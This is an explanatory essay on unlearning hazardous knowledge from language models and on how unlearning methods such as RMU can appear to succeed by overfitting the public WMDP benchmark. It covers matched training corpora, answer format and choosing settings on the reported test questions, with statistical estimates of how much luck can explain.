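# When the removal of hazardous knowledge is fitted to the public benchmark that scores it

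## The benchmark, the scoring rule and what overfitting means here

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Much of the early work concerned privacy and copyright, where a person or a publisher wanted particular data removed. Newer work tries to remove whole fields of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, pick up this knowledge because the vast collections of text they learn from include virology papers and tutorials on breaking into computers.

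Developers mostly deal with this by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, though, and users keep finding wordings ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusal. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement of a research paper with the same title, argues for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. Virologists and security staff who need the knowledge for their work would get supervised access to an unmodified version. The argument covers models that a company keeps on its own servers, but not models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can teach those the material again.

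A model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet inspect them to confirm that a fact is missing. So researchers ask the model questions and count the right answers. For hazardous knowledge, most researchers have used the same set of questions since 2024.

### What WMDP contains

Those questions come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark has 3,668 public four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions (1,520, 2,225 and 412 respectively), and almost all of those later removed were on biology and cybersecurity. Scores from the two versions are closely related but not interchangeable.

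The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public list of questions on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that correlates with the dangerous material, borders on it or forms a component of it. Experts removed anything they judged sensitive, two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. After this screening, the team kept 122 biology questions private. The approach assumes that a model which loses the neighbouring knowledge will also lose the dangerous knowledge.

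The word "knowledge" doesn't quite fit the cybersecurity part. In the first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were in categories named for reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions and dissecting network packets. Judging by those names, nearly half the questions test whether a model can read code or network traffic, which is closer to a skill than to a fact that could be deleted.

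Li and colleagues use the benchmark to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to rank methods for removing that knowledge. Ranking demands more of the questions than measuring does, because people developing removal methods are trying to lower the score.

### How a model gets its score

Every model receives the same prompt, which consists of a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, the question, four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The prompt contains no worked examples, a set-up called zero-shot. Small changes in a prompt can shift a language model's score, so Li and colleagues used the default wording of lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source testing program.

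Here is an invented question in that form, with bread baking standing in for the hazardous subject:

> Which of these sugars can ordinary baker's yeast not ferment?
> A. Glucose
> B. Fructose
> C. Lactose
> D. Sucrose
> Answer:

The right answer is C. A language model assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word (a "token") that might come next. Suppose that after "Answer:" it gives 30 per cent to C, 12 to D, 8 to A and 5 to B, with the other 45 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters, without having the model write anything, and marks the question right because C has the highest.

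The benchmark score, or accuracy, is the share of questions that come out right this way:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions whose likeliest letter is the correct one}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on average, which is the chance level. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) scores models by this rule and treats the result as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the knowledge. Most of the field interprets it the same way.

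Now suppose that after unlearning the model gives 13 per cent to D, 12 to C, 11 to A and 10 to B. The evaluator marks the question wrong, although lactose (C) is only one percentage point behind the model's first choice. The test also doesn't ask the model to name the sugar in its own words. Over a thousand questions this crudeness partly averages out, since a model that slightly favours correct answers will pick them more than a quarter of the time. But the rule records only which letter ranks first, so we can infer little from a given accuracy score about how much the model knows.

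The scoring rule can also vary. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in a test collection hosted by the UK government, uses the same 3,668 questions but instructs the model to write out "ANSWER:" and a letter. A model that produces only gibberish should score close to zero under that rule, but it would score about 25% under the likeliest-letter rule, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability.

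### RMU, the method that came with the benchmark

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside the questions. RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. It scrambles them when the text is hazardous and keeps them close to their original values when it is not.

RMU needs two bodies of text. The forget corpus represents the knowledge to remove. It consists of research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set represents what the model should keep, and here it is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU also needs two copies of the model, a frozen one and one that it updates.

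Before training starts, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and fixes it for the whole run. It then feeds a batch from the forget corpus to the updated copy and measures, at one chosen layer, how far the activations lie from $u$ multiplied by a constant $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

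Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text $x_f$. Reducing this loss pushes the activation vector of every token in hazardous text towards the same meaningless direction. The later layers then receive noise of unusual size instead of information about the text, and can make little use of it.

A batch from the retain set goes through both copies, and the retain loss measures how far the updated copy has drifted from the frozen one:

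$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

RMU adds the two with a weight $\alpha$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

and adjusts the weights of the updated copy to bring the total down. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory, and it alternates between biology and cybersecurity batches. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, a search over settings led to layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$. With that weight, a given drift on ordinary text costs 1,200 times as much as an equally large miss on hazardous text.

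The first release included a related method, CUT, which steered activations along the difference between two prompts, one telling the model it was a novice at a topic and the other that it was an expert. RMU replaced that direction with a random one. The team did not apply either method to chemistry, where it doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

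Neither of RMU's losses contains a question or an answer. Li and colleagues did not assume access to the WMDP questions, because they wanted methods that remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge using limited samples of it. Any fit to the benchmark that RMU may show therefore did not come from training on the test items.

### The 2024 results

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice knowledge test that researchers use to check that other abilities survive, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. Three older unlearning methods that the team adapted for comparison did much worse, either leaving WMDP scores well above chance or greatly reducing MMLU scores.

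In whole questions, the biology result means about 811 right answers before removal and 397 after, where guessing would give 318. Such scores are above chance, though the common description "near random" is fair. A model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would typically score within about 1.2 points of 25%, and 31.2% is five times as far away. For cybersecurity, the typical error is about 1 point and the score is 3.2 points above chance. The excess could come from leftover hazardous knowledge, or from general knowledge and test-taking sense that nobody wanted to remove.

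The small overall loss on MMLU also hides a large loss in virology. When Li and colleagues broke down CUT's results by subject, Zephyr-7B's score barely changed on college biology (65.3 to 64.6) but fell from 52.4 to 22.9, which is below chance, on MMLU's ordinary virology questions. CUT had removed introductory virology along with whatever hazardous virology it removed.

These figures are historical and come from a model that was small even then, but the benchmark is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a new method on WMDP, includes Zephyr-7B among its models, and describes the ideal unlearned model as one that scores about 25 per cent on WMDP with MMLU intact. In its comparisons, gradient ascent, which trains a model to find the forget corpus less and less likely, took Zephyr-7B close to that ideal on WMDP, with 24.7 on biology and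 24.3 on cybersecurity. It also reduced MMLU from 60.8 to 24.3, because the model had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any sort. The paper concludes that low WMDP accuracy alone is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

Their own run of RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 40.9, nearly ten points above the 2024 figure, and with a far larger loss on MMLU. Their MMLU average is skewed towards subjects near biosecurity and cybersecurity, so it isn't directly comparable with the older one. The biology scores are at least roughly comparable, and they suggest that a published WMDP score depends on the method's settings as well as the method itself.

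### Overfitting, and four things a method can fit

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. In unlearning, a low score is the good result, so a method overfits to WMDP when it reduces the model's score more than it reduces the model's hazardous knowledge.

MMLU cannot detect this overfitting, because a method could leave every general ability intact, bring the score on the public questions down to 25, and still leave the model able to explain most of the hazardous material when asked in another way. Li and colleagues warned early on that benchmarking on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Overfitting does not require bad faith. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress, attributes it to the structure of the benchmarks and the pressure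 to publish quickly. If a benchmark does not clearly define which data a method should unlearn, the test questions are the only firm target, and researchers will gradually fit their methods to them.

Methods can differ in what they fit, though, and the differences matter for detecting overfitting. Suppose again that bread baking is the forbidden subject and the yeast question is one of the public questions.

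A method may fit *single questions*. The model learns to answer the yeast question wrongly but still explains, when asked why a milk dough tastes sweet, that yeast doesn't ferment milk sugar. This risk is clearest when researchers train on the benchmark's own questions. *EvoMU* (2026), which searches for good unlearning objectives by an evolutionary procedure, uses the WMDP biology questions as its forget set and then measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on WMDP biology. Accuracy would drop sharply whether the model had lost knowledge of the field or only the answers to the 1,273 questions.

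Fit to *sources* is less obvious, because the method may never see a question. Suppose the question writers worked from twelve baking manuals, and the forget corpus consists of the same twelve. The model may lose what the manuals contain and keep the rest of its baking knowledge. New questions would expose this only if they came from a different manual. The WMDP biology corpus includes the papers that the question writers used. The cybersecurity corpus is less closely tied to its questions. *SHRED* (2026) found a keyword from the correct answer somewhere in the corpus for 92.9 per cent of biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences.

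When the removal is fit to *format*, the model keeps the facts but fails a baking question that has four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". It correctly answers "lactose" when the same question is asked as an ordinary sentence.

The *scoring rule* is narrower than the format because it covers only what the evaluator reads from the model's output. Unlearning might leave the model with a strong tendency to rank A first on any question about bread. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, its accuracy would then be about 25%, even if it retained the knowledge needed to answer them. An evaluator who kept the same prompt but let the model write a sentence and graded that might find the knowledge at once.

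One method can do several of these things at the same time, and a low public score looks the same in every case.

### Two working measures

To compare results across models and question sets, it helps to have a number for how much of the original performance survives. Raw accuracy serves badly. A fall from 64 to 31 and a fall from 44 to 28 look very different, yet in both cases most of the distance to chance has gone. The *retained share* corrects for the starting point:

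$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning} - \text{floor}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning} - \text{floor}}$$

A value of 1 means that unlearning changed nothing, and 0 means that the model sits at the floor. The *overfitting gap* then compares two question sets:

$$\text{overfitting gap} = \text{retained share on new questions} - \text{retained share on the public questions}$$

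Neither is an established measure from the unlearning literature. Both are home-made tools for the comparisons that follow.

The floor is the accuracy expected from a working model that lacks only the hazardous knowledge. The simplest choice is chance level, 25. With that floor, RMU's retained share is (31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25) = 0.16 on biology and 3.2 / 19.0 = 0.17 on cybersecurity, so the two results are about equally strong by this measure, even though the raw drops differ. The true floor may be above 25. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) estimates about 30 for the cybersecurity questions on one model. A higher floor lowers the retained share, and a score below the floor makes it negative, a sign that the method has removed more than it should.

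Suppose a model scores 60 on a fresh set of biology questions before unlearning and 42 after, where chance is 25. Its margin over chance falls from 35 to 17, so its retained share is 17 / 35, or 0.49. If its retained share on the public questions is 0.16, the overfitting gap is 0.33. About a third of the model's original margin over chance is therefore lost on the public questions but remains on the fresh ones.

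The new questions must cover the same knowledge as the public ones, because otherwise a positive gap may show only that the method never targeted their subject. There must also be enough of them. With 100 questions, the sampling error in accuracy after unlearning is about 5 points, or 0.14 of retained share in the invented case, so a gap of 0.1 could not be distinguished from sampling error. A gap of zero rules out only the kinds of overfitting that the new questions could have exposed. If they come from the same papers, use the same four-choice format and are scored by the same likeliest-letter rule, a method that fits the sources, the format or the rule will pass as easily as one that removed the knowledge.

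## How the training texts are tied to the test questions

RMU never trains on a WMDP question, but its forget corpus can come from any source, and the team that assembled the WMDP corpora also had the questions. A method can therefore fit the test through its training texts. The texts match the questions closely for biology and loosely for cybersecurity, and each case distorts the score differently.

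### Where the two corpora came from

For the biology forget corpus, Li and colleagues gathered papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, and included the papers that the experts had used to write the questions. They also built a retain set of general biology papers, leaving out every paper in the forget corpus and using keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. They never trained on this retain set because RMU worked better with WikiText, but they released the set for others. Anyone who trains on both sets is using the test questions to separate the biology a model should lose from the biology it should keep.

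To build the cybersecurity corpus, the team searched GitHub for terms related to the benchmark's topics. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, then graded each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail on offensive operations, and the team kept only passages that scored 9 or more. The grading instructions excluded textbooks and general resources that lacked enough detail to act on. The corpus covers the same subjects as the questions, but the published account contains no indication that the question writers worked from it.

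The mix of questions suggests a mismatch. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 271 test textbook background knowledge, which the grader tended to reject. Many others test the ability to read code or network traffic, and deleting a document does not obviously remove that skill.

### The keyword audit

*SHRED*, which introduces an unlearning method that needs no retain set, also tries to measure the overlap between the training corpus and the test questions. It takes the correct answer to each question, drops common words and words shorter than seven characters, and checks whether any remaining word appears anywhere in the corpus. The overlap by this measure is 92.9 per cent for biology and 46.1 per cent for cybersecurity.

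The yeast question shows how crude the procedure is. Its answer, "lactose", has exactly seven letters, so it would count as a match if one document in a baking corpus listed lactose among the contents of milk powder and never mentioned yeast. If the answer to another question were "salt", the procedure would find nothing, even in a corpus that explained the fact at length. *SHRED* treats 46.1 per cent as an upper bound on what the corpus could teach, but the true figure could be higher because the procedure ignores short words.

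To see how many matches were real, the researchers read the first five cybersecurity questions that had a match. Four were coincidences. In one, "address" meant a location in a program's memory in the question and a network card's identifier in the document. In another, the shared word was "checksum", but the question asked what a given program would print. The fifth match reflected shared knowledge, but the document showed a command for one service and the question asked about another, so a model would have had to generalise from the example.

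From this the paper estimates that the corpus really covers 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46.1 per cent is 9.2 per cent, slightly below that range, but the small sample is a much bigger problem. With one real match in five drawn at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Real coverage could then be anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to a third of the questions. The five weren't drawn at random either, and neighbouring questions in a file may resemble each other. The paper also shows only one matching document per question, although a word as common as "address" probably occurs in many.

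The team did not inspect any biology matches. Almost any long biological word will appear somewhere in a large collection of virology papers, so the 92.9 per cent probably includes many coincidences too. Li and colleagues' statement that the source papers are in the corpus is better evidence of a close tie in biology.

### Opposite errors in biology and cybersecurity

When the training texts overlap closely with the test questions, as in biology, removal can look more general than it is, because the model may have lost only what the source papers contain.

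MMLU's virology questions offer a partial check on RMU. They date from 2020, four years before WMDP, so nobody wrote them from the WMDP papers with this test in mind. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on them fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, which is practically chance. RMU's effect clearly reaches beyond the source papers, so a narrow fit to them is unlikely to explain the model's low WMDP biology score. Narrow fit is a stronger concern for more precise methods. A method that removes only what its texts state would appear successful on WMDP biology even if the model kept the rest of its virology knowledge.

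Poor overlap causes the opposite error. If the corpus doesn't contain the answers, a large fall in the score has to come from wider damage to the model's knowledge of the domain. A rough calculation for cybersecurity, which doesn't depend on the sample of five, supports this. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 19.0 points above chance to 3.2, a fall of 15.8 points. Suppose every keyword match was real and the model knew the matched questions about as well as the others. Removing all of that knowledge would lower the score by 46.1 per cent of 19 points, or 8.8 points. At the paper's estimate of 10 to 15 per cent coverage, the fall would be only 2 or 3 points, not far from the 3 to 5 points that SHRED's own, more narrowly aimed method achieved.

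On these assumptions, close to half of the fall in RMU's score, and possibly most of it, came from questions that the corpus does not answer. The argument would weaken if the model had known the matched questions much better than the rest, which the audit did not examine. But results on MMLU's computer security questions also support it. Li and colleagues report that scores on these questions fell from 65 to 45 per cent for Zephyr-7B, and from 84 to 46 per cent for Yi-34B, a larger open model, while overall MMLU scores fell by only one or two points.

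Whether this is a fault depends on the goal of unlearning. A model that has become bad at computer security in general is less useful to attackers, but also to defenders. A cybersecurity score near 25 is therefore little evidence that a method removed offensive knowledge selectively. *SHRED* concludes that this part of the benchmark measures ability in the domain more than memory of a particular corpus.

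### Corpora written from the questions

Some researchers match the training texts to the test questions by writing the texts from the questions. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) wanted a removal method whose effects survive later attempts to train the knowledge back in. They started from a cleaned subset of WMDP and kept questions whose correct answer was shorter than 60 characters, excluding those with answers such as "none of the above". This left 189 biology questions and 298 cybersecurity questions, about 15 per cent of each part of the benchmark. For each question, they had GPT-4.1 write 20 simple sentences restating the tested fact and trained on three of them.

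In the baking example, two such sentences might be:

> Ordinary baker's yeast cannot ferment lactose.
> Lactose is a sugar that baker's yeast leaves unfermented.

The team had practical reasons for each choice. Long answers consist mostly of harmless words, which makes it hard to measure whether the model still recalls the hazardous part. Keeping the training sentences short also limits the harmless words in them. An earlier corpus, also generated from WMDP questions, padded each fact with remarks about the need for careful oversight, and Sondej and colleagues found that unlearning such padding does more damage to the model's ordinary language. They used only three of the 20 sentences because, they report, adding more made unlearning worse. They suspect that the first sentences GPT-4.1 wrote were the best.

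This is close to EvoMU, which trains on the benchmark questions themselves. The training texts here leave out the four options and the word "Answer:", but they include every fact on which the researchers will test the model.

Sondej and colleagues divide the questions into two halves. A simulated attacker retrains the model on sentences from one half, and the researchers then measure recall on the other, which they call held-out. This description could mislead a reader, because the second half is held out only from the attacker. The unlearning method uses a biology forget corpus of 567 sentences, three for each of the 189 questions across both halves.

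Such a score is still informative about the method. Every method in the comparison trains on the same sentences and stops at the same limit on how much the model's predictions for ordinary text may change. Under these conditions, closeness to the test does not by itself produce a low score. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the average probability per token of the correct biology answer was 0.160 before unlearning. It was 0.159 after RMU and 0.017 after RepSelect, both with settings chosen for resistance to later retraining. RepSelect can therefore remove listed facts with little side effect, and the removal carries over from the training sentences to another wording.

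This test can't show that the method removes facts missing from the training corpus. A developer worried about biological weapons has no complete list of dangerous facts, and would rely on the method to remove the ones the corpus leaves out. The selection of questions adds to the problem, since facts with short, separable answers are probably the easiest to target. A more demanding experiment would apply the method to sentences about one half of the questions and measure the score on the other half, using the split the researchers already have.

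A forget corpus can also share the test's format without using its content. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the researchers turned the WMDP cybersecurity corpora into question-and-answer pairs and trained on those. The facts came from the corpora, so the method had no information about which ones the benchmark tests. It still lowered multiple-choice accuracy by about 21 points on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. That drop cannot come from training on a list of the tested facts, although training on questions may have helped in other ways.

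### Thirty documents instead of six hundred

If unlearning worked by deleting the contents of its texts, a smaller corpus should remove less. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Zephyr-7B in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. ("Coreset" is an older machine learning term for a small subset of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole.) The WMDP forget corpora contain about 25,000 articles, but standard RMU runs use only the first 600 for each subject, so a run may leave out most of the papers behind the questions. The team compared unlearning on those 600 documents with unlearning on random samples of them.

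| Documents used by RMU | Passes through them | Biology score | MMLU after biology unlearning | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 26.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 27.6 | 56.7 | 26.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 28.0 | 56.7 | 26.7 |

Thirty documents lowered the scores about as far as 600 did. The amount of training was nearly the same, because the 30 documents were read 20 times each and the 600 only once, so only the variety of the text changed. With six documents, RMU needed more than 70 passes to reach a comparable biology score. The effect also appeared with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget corpus as examples of what not to write, although NPO needed about 30 documents.

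These numbers are hard to explain by fact-by-fact deletion. Between the first and last rows of the table, the model lost about 467 correct biology answers. If it lost them because the documents contained them, each of the 30 documents would have had to contain about 16 answers, or nearly 80 with only six documents. Choosing documents by more elaborate criteria did not clearly work better than choosing them at random, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a few crucial papers either.

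Pal and colleagues suggest that RMU's effect comes mostly from keywords in the training texts. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each sample that concerned chemistry, biology or disease, discarded the rest, and ran RMU on what remained. These terms alone, without grammar or any statement of fact, produced most of the fall in the biology score. They also found that a random 5 per cent of the documents contains about 14 per cent of the keywords in the full set, and they propose this concentration as one reason small samples work.

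The first of these findings is strong evidence that RMU does not need the facts. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned model reacts to individual words, because a list of virology terms also identifies the subject. The keyword runs also lasted 300 passes, against 20 for the ordinary 5 per cent sample, so the two aren't closely matched. The 14 per cent figure adds little, because common words recur and a random twentieth of almost any large text will contain well over a twentieth of its vocabulary. And if 86 per cent of the keywords are missing from the sample while the score falls just as far, the effect must either spread to words that weren't in the training text or depend on a small number of very frequent ones.

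The other explanation is that the task is easy. The documents may be so alike that a few are enough to identify the whole subject, and Pal and colleagues suspect that this redundancy plays a part. One of their results outside WMDP supports this explanation. It comes from MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model forget books it was trained on, in this case the Harry Potter novels. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.6 out of 100 for continuing the text word for word. RMU lowered this to 5.4 when applied to the whole forget set and to 4.0 when applied to a random twentieth of it. Both scores are below the 14.3 of a model that had never trained on the books. A random twentieth of the text cannot reveal which sentences the rest contains, so RMU evidently disrupted the model on anything resembling the sample.

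The two explanations are compatible. RMU easily lowers a model's WMDP score because it only has to disrupt the model on a recognisable kind of text, and keywords may be one way the model recognises it. Any keywords that trigger the disruption must be more specific than general biological vocabulary, since Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's college biology score by only about five points (68.1 to 63.2) while it wiped out the model's performance on virology. To separate the effect of words from that of subject matter, researchers would need hazardous questions phrased without technical terms and harmless ones full of them.

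Unlearning from more documents may still help, even when the benchmark score does not show it. Pal and colleagues used NPO to unlearn from samples of different sizes, which produced models with about the same WMDP scores, and then trained those models further on unrelated material. In at least one setting, the models that had unlearned from small samples regained more of their biology knowledge, and faster.

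## Choosing settings by the score that is then reported

A method can fit the benchmark even if its training texts have nothing to do with the questions, because researchers still have to choose its settings. For RMU, they choose a layer, a steering strength, a retain weight and a length of training, and other methods require similar choices. If they try several combinations, score each resulting model on WMDP and publish the lowest score, they have used the questions to build the model.

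### Validation questions and test questions

In ordinary machine learning, researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training part, compare settings on the validation part, and use the test part once, at the end, to measure the model they have picked. The validation and test questions have to be separate because the best score in any comparison is partly due to luck.

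Suppose twelve versions of a model have lost the same amount of baking knowledge, and each would get 30 per cent of an endless supply of baking questions right. On one set of 100 questions, their scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will typically be 22 or 23. A researcher who picks that version and reports its score overstates the removal by about seven points. On 100 fresh questions, the same version would score about 30.

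WMDP does not come with such a division. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) describe each of its three subsets as a single test split in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, a study of how the multiple-choice format affects refusals. Researchers could still make their own split. If they chose settings on half of the 1,273 biology questions and reported accuracy on the other half, a lucky choice would no longer lower the reported score. The smaller sample would make that score less precise, raising its standard error (the typical sampling error) from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points at an accuracy of 30 per cent. The split also would not expose a method that fits the questions' sources or format, because both halves share them.

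### The search in the WMDP paper

For RMU, Li and colleagues searched over the layer, the number of training batches, the retain weight and the steering strength. They also tuned the older methods in their comparison, trying 36 combinations of settings each for LLMU and SSD. LLMU trains a model to answer badly on the forget corpus, and SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget corpus than for other text. Tuning the competitors is good practice, because tuning only the new method biases the comparison in its favor.

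The paper mentions no separate validation questions, which suggests that the team compared settings on the same WMDP questions that it then reported, but this is an inference from the omission. It would fit the purpose of the benchmark, which Li and colleagues designed as an automatic test that other researchers could "readily iterate on", unlike companies' private evaluations. Iterating on a public test means scoring a model, adjusting the method and scoring again.

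Unlearning also gives researchers an unusually strong reason to look at the test score while they work. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed training runs on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has learned facts about 200 invented authors and must forget some of them. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while the test measures of forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A researcher watching only the loss could not have known when to stop, so researchers have to use trial and error and judge each trial by some evaluation. Yang and colleagues tuned each existing method for seven rounds on TOFU and found that good settings transferred poorly to other models and datasets.

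### How researchers chose settings in 2026

When Yang and colleagues moved from TOFU to WMDP, they took the best TOFU settings for each of seven methods and ran five more rounds of tuning. They judged the candidates by the full benchmark metrics, which are accuracy on MMLU and a single number combining accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. The main text does not mention a validation split. The tuning took only about seven GPU-hours per method, so a much longer search would be feasible. They also propose averaging the weights of existing models and keeping the mixture with the best evaluation results. This saves about 60 per cent of the computing time but uses the test questions at least as often.

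Some methods need no training, so testing a candidate setting takes a single evaluation. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), Turani, Parraga and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and rotate the model's activations whenever a query resembles the forget corpus. For TOFU, they describe trying ten rotation strengths and choosing the layer and strength with one evaluation per pair. On WMDP, they report that Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90 to 58.05.

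Wang and colleagues tuned their own method by grid search, trying every combination of a few values for each setting. For the competing methods, they used published settings where these existed and otherwise reported the best result of a grid search. They don't mention validation questions for WMDP in their description of the set-up. For TOFU, they plot the reported measures against the strength of one penalty and adopt the value with the best balance.

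On WMDP, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, instead set each method's forgetting strength so that MMLU accuracy, originally 45 per cent on their small model, fell to about 35. This rule does not directly use the WMDP score to choose the reported model, which removes most of the chance of picking one that scored well by luck. It also compares the methods at a similar loss of general ability, though that loss is about ten points. On TOFU, by contrast, they selected each method's best model by the product of a measure of forgetting and a measure of lost utility, and reported that product in the same table.

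The clearest exception is *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tune a single weight on a small validation slice. They keep the final evaluation questions and answers out of training, model selection and the decision of when to stop. Their WMDP table, however, covers only physics, law and economics, three harmless MMLU subjects used as extra unlearning tasks, and contains no hazardous questions.

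A paper may have used a validation split without mentioning it. But when a paper describes the scores used to choose its settings, they are usually the same scores it reports as results.

### How much luck can explain

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. For a model with a true accuracy of 30 per cent, the standard error on the biology questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1273}} \approx 0.013,$$

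or 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose that a researcher tries 36 settings, all equally good, whose sampling errors are independent. The lowest of 36 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.12 standard errors below the mean, so the winner would look about 2.7 points better than it is. That is about 35 questions.

Real errors are not independent. All the candidates start from the same model and answer the same questions, and a question that one of them finds easy will often be easy for the others. Luck that they all share cannot favour one over another. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$, the expected advantage of the winner shrinks to

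$$\text{lucky gain} \approx z_N \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $z_N$ is the figure for $N$ settings, 2.12 in the example above.

| Settings tried | Lucky gain if errors are independent | With correlation 0.5 | With correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 points | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

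The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of settings tried. Trying 1,000 settings instead of 36 adds only about 1.5 points. The table also assumes that no setting is truly better than the rest. If one is better by five points, it will usually score highest because it is better, and luck will add less.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by 32.5 points, which is more than luck could plausibly explain. A few points matter more when the score is close to chance. For example, if a model scored 63.7 before unlearning and its true accuracy afterwards is 30, its retained share is 0.13 with a floor of 25. If a lucky choice of settings makes the reported score 27.3, the retained share appears to be 0.06, and a reader will think the model kept about half as much knowledge as it did.

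Luck can also determine which of two methods scores better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, mixing models lowered the seven methods' combined WMDP scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The standard error of the combined score is about 0.8 points, and the best of six equally good, independent candidates would gain about 1.0 point by luck. Selection alone could therefore produce an improvement in forgetting this large, although the tuned models used for comparison had also been selected, so part of the luck should cancel. The gains on MMLU, a much larger test, reach 4.9 points and are harder to attribute to luck.

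Turani and colleagues report a cybersecurity score of 26.47 for their method and 28.20 for RMU, where lower is better. If the sampling errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this lead of 1.7 would be weak evidence even without any selection. The three lowest biology scores that Koh and colleagues report are 36.45, 36.45 and 37.31, which is effectively a tie.

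Unequal tuning can distort a comparison far more than luck can. On Zephyr-7B's biology score, Wang and colleagues' run of RMU differed from the original run by almost ten points, more than twice the lead of about four points that their own method had over RMU.

### Settings that break the answer format

A score that is low only by luck won't stay low on new questions. But a setting that stops the model from using its knowledge to pick the right letter will lower the score on new questions too, if they are in the same format.

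Suppose an unlearning method for baking has two settings. With the first, the model loses most of its baking knowledge and scores 31 per cent. The second leaves most of the knowledge in place but disrupts the model's choice among A, B, C and D on questions about bread, and the model scores 26 per cent. A researcher who searches for the lowest score will choose the second setting. Using a validation split would lead to the same choice, since validation questions in the same format would give the same ranking.

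There is some evidence that such damage is possible. Epifantsev and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been through unlearning, and looked for the parts that raise the probability of all four answer letters, whichever is correct. They then switched off the ten attention heads with the largest effect (attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another). On a group of WMDP questions, the average probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed it little. An unlearning method that disrupts such heads could lower the WMDP score without changing what the model knows about viruses. The experiment doesn't show that any published method does this.

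A search based only on WMDP scores would also favour a wrecked model, such as the one that gradient ascent produced. Adding MMLU scores to the search rules out such models, but it will still favour damage that appears only on hazardous subjects as readily as a real loss of the hazardous knowledge, because both produce low WMDP scores and high MMLU scores.

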